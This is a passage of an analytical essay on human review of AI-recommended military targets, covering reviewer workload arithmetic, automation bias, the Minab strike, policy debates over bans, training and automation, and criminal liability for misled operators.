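### How many targets a reviewer can check

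Suppose that an independent check takes ten minutes and one reviewer receives 60 nominations an hour. The reviewer can check six of them, so 54, or nine in ten, go unchecked. In general, if *R* reviewers each need *t* minutes per check and receive *N* nominations an hour between them,

share that they can check = 60*R* ÷ (*t* × *N*), up to a maximum of 1

Checking every nomination requires ten times as many reviewers, a tenth as many nominations, or one-minute checks instead of ten-minute ones. To compare these options, suppose also that 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, and that a ten-minute check catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones while a one-minute check catches 40 per cent. Assume too that reviewers never reject a correct target and that they approve any nomination they have no time to check.

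| Arrangement | Checked per hour | Wrong targets approved per hour | Correct targets approved per hour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, ten-minute checks | 6 of 60 | 2.73 | 57 | Most errors get through |
| Ten reviewers, ten-minute checks | 60 of 60 | 0.30 | 57 | About 42 trained people to cover every hour of the week |
| One reviewer, six nominations an hour | 6 of 6 | 0.03 | 5.7 | Nine in ten attacks delayed or given up |
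| One reviewer, one-minute checks | 60 of 60 | 1.80 | 57 | Weaker checks, though records show that someone reviewed every target |

On these assumptions, a quick check of every nomination stops more errors than a thorough check of a tenth of them (1.2 an hour against 0.27). But a quick check that uses the same data as the software may catch almost nothing, which would remove this advantage. A reviewer with little time could do better by saving thorough checks for the riskiest nominations, such as those based on old records or those for targets near schools. Commanders could also forbid the approval of unchecked targets, but with one reviewer this would slow attacks as much as cutting the number of nominations would.

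The pace in Iran did not by itself rule out ten-minute checks. Checking the first day's thousand targets would have taken about 167 hours, or seven reviewers on duty around the clock. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which would need two to four reviewers. Planners may also have chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had more time. But ten minutes may be far too short to find out whether a former barracks is now a school. If each check took two hours, the first day's targets would have needed about 83 reviewers on duty around the clock.

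After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could make checks much faster, but their quality depends on whether the new software draws on sources that the original recommendation did not use.

### The case for banning some uses

If people approve almost everything a machine recommends, their approval offers little protection. Supporters of a ban can point to the 11 students in the life-support experiment who opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that adding a human at the end of the process creates only a "nominal appearance" of control. Adding one there also draws attention away from earlier stages, such as data preparation, where the Minab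 error seems to have started. Coco adds that people in a strict hierarchy may hesitate to contradict an expensive system.

Research on soldiers is less discouraging. West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice, and Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted intelligence officers. Neither group worked at wartime speed, but their results count against the claim that human approval is always a formality.

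A ban on autonomous weapons also would not cover Maven and Lavender, because a person approves the targets. The contract terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed had the same gap. Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of its model for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Those terms would not have stopped an officer from approving a bad recommendation.

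A narrower ban would forbid attacks on people when the reviewer has no evidence apart from the software's label. The case for this ban does not depend on automation bias, because even a fully attentive reviewer cannot check a label without other evidence. Outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance, and the ban might not save lives if analysts working without software make just as many mistakes. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without the software.

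### The case for training and design

Lauren Kahn, lead author on the cadet study, agrees that a "human in the loop" can create a false sense of security. But *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) concludes that armed forces may be unusually well placed to manage the risk, because they decide who uses a system, how those people train, and what tests the equipment must pass. The simulator experiments partly support this conclusion, since practice with failures made people check more and some displays helped them reject bad advice.

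Her argument shows that armed forces could keep real human control, but not that they will. Patriot crews kept making errors like those of 2003 after the Army changed their training. Training also cannot give reviewers more time or information. In the Minab case, a well-trained reviewer might have asked for a second source, but the civilian-harm specialists who could have supplied one were not involved.

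ARI, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to write some of the conditions into law. Before the Pentagon buys an AI system, the maker would have to document the system's training data and known failures. People would also get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Defensive systems that must react at once would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule.

Five seconds may be enough to stop an obviously wrong attack, but it is far too short for an independent check. Even the Israeli officer who described taking 20 seconds would have met a five-second standard. The documentation rule looks more useful, because a buyer could learn from the documentation which kinds of target the software tends to get wrong.

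### The case for more automation

Human control sometimes makes a system less safe. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and Kahn explains that manual corrections make a crash more likely. The same reasoning could apply to missile defence, where people must judge a threat in seconds, and to drones that lose their radio link.

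The catapult is a favourable case because launches are much alike, engineers can test the computer thousands of times, and everyone sees at once whether a launch worked. But an armed force that bombs a building may never learn who was inside, so it has no reliable way to judge its software. ARI points out that image-recognition software trained on pictures of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The software may also be confident when it is wrong. Automation is attractive in war partly because events move too fast for people, but that speed also leaves people little chance of noticing such a mistake.

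*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the first US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after the technology arrived, but this does not show that the AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. The expectation that more automation will protect civilians still needs evidence to support it.

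The case for automation is stronger when it can only stop an attack. For instance, if a map shows a school at the target's coordinates, software might block the strike until somebody investigates. If the software blocks a strike by mistake, the attacker loses time or a target, but no civilian dies in the strike. The remaining danger is an omission error, in which staff treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike.

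### The case against command policy and tempo

Other critics think the focus should be on institutional decisions rather than the operator's mind. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The administration also broadened the categories of target and let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Meanwhile the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a companion system.

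These decisions would have weakened checking regardless of the psychology of the people who remained. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. At 300 to 500 targets a day, however, a two-day pause would delay 600 to 1,000 attacks and give the enemy time to move.

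This explanation fits what is known about Minab better than automation bias alone, because it accounts for the missing specialists as well as the hurry. Its weakness is that nobody knows how much difference the old programme would have made. In the judgement of current and former officials who spoke to Allam, it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. Bloomberg's sources also blamed staff for trusting Maven too much, so policy may not be the only cause.

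Policy and psychology also affect each other. A commander who demands 60 approvals an hour makes operators more likely to stop checking. Commanders can also over-trust the software and assume that a longer target list is a better one. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed.

An experiment could test whether reviewers approve wrong targets because of time pressure or automation bias. The same reviewers would use the same software at two speeds, and a few of the targets would be wrong in ways they could detect from other sources. If they caught nearly all of the wrong targets at the slower speed, commanders could fix most of the problem by adding staff or slowing down. If they still approved many, more time would not be enough.

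### When the operator takes the blame

When an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

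An approval button can have this effect even if nobody intends it. The reviewer's name is on the record, while the people who kept the outdated database or set the pace are harder to identify. If a reviewer had one minute for a check that needed ten, knowing that a human made the final call does little to show who was at fault. Billings had raised a similar objection on behalf of air traffic controllers.

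Military practice does not always follow Elish's pattern. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and disciplined nobody in the F/A-18 case. These decisions spared the operators but did not hold anyone else accountable for the training and rules that had contributed to the deaths.

### Whether a misled operator can commit a war crime

Coco imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle and requests permission to fire. The operator trusts the drone's identification and approves the strike. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians generally requires that the operator knew the people in the car were civilians and intended to attack them. An operator who honestly believed the car was a military vehicle would not meet either requirement.

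The belief does not have to be reasonable. A court may treat a very unreasonable belief as a sign that the defendant is lying, but if it accepts that the belief was honest, the defence succeeds. The scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that "wilful blindness", or deliberately avoiding the truth, should count as knowledge. The court had not adopted this in any judgment when Coco wrote in 2023, and prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

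A different crime covers attacks on military targets that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. For this crime, the attacker must actually have judged the harm excessive. An operator who left that judgement to the software may never have made it.

Some courts have used a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means recognising that a bad result is possible and going ahead anyway. This could cover an operator who suspected that the machine was wrong. It would not cover one who trusted the machine so completely that the possibility of error never came to mind, so the most biased operator would have the best defence. An operator who had learned about automation bias in training would find it harder to deny knowing the risk.

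Negligence would cover more cases, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. National laws can use that standard, though the statute of the international court generally does not. A court would still have to decide what a reasonable reviewer could do in the time available. If that is very little, the speed of the operation may excuse the reviewer.

If the operator lacked the intent required for a crime, the commander may not be liable either. Coco explains that command responsibility normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat any prohibited act as enough, whatever the state of mind of whoever carried it out, but courts have not adopted their view.

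The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime in the Minab strike by attacking a civilian object. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. If the people who approved the strike honestly believed the site was still a military facility, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent under the international court's statute.

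Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a new offence based on negligence, or one that requires no guilty state of mind, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. He also suggests making operators explain in full why they approved a target. At 60 nominations an hour, explanations that took five minutes each would require five more reviewers. The threat of punishment might make operators more careful, as accountability did in Skitka's experiments, but only if they have time to take more care.

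If operators lack the time to check each target, a stricter offence would make them legally responsible for errors they had little chance to prevent, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Lawmakers could instead apply the offence to commanders who order more approvals than their staff can check. Prosecutors would then need records of how many target nominations arrived, how many people reviewed them and how long each review took.
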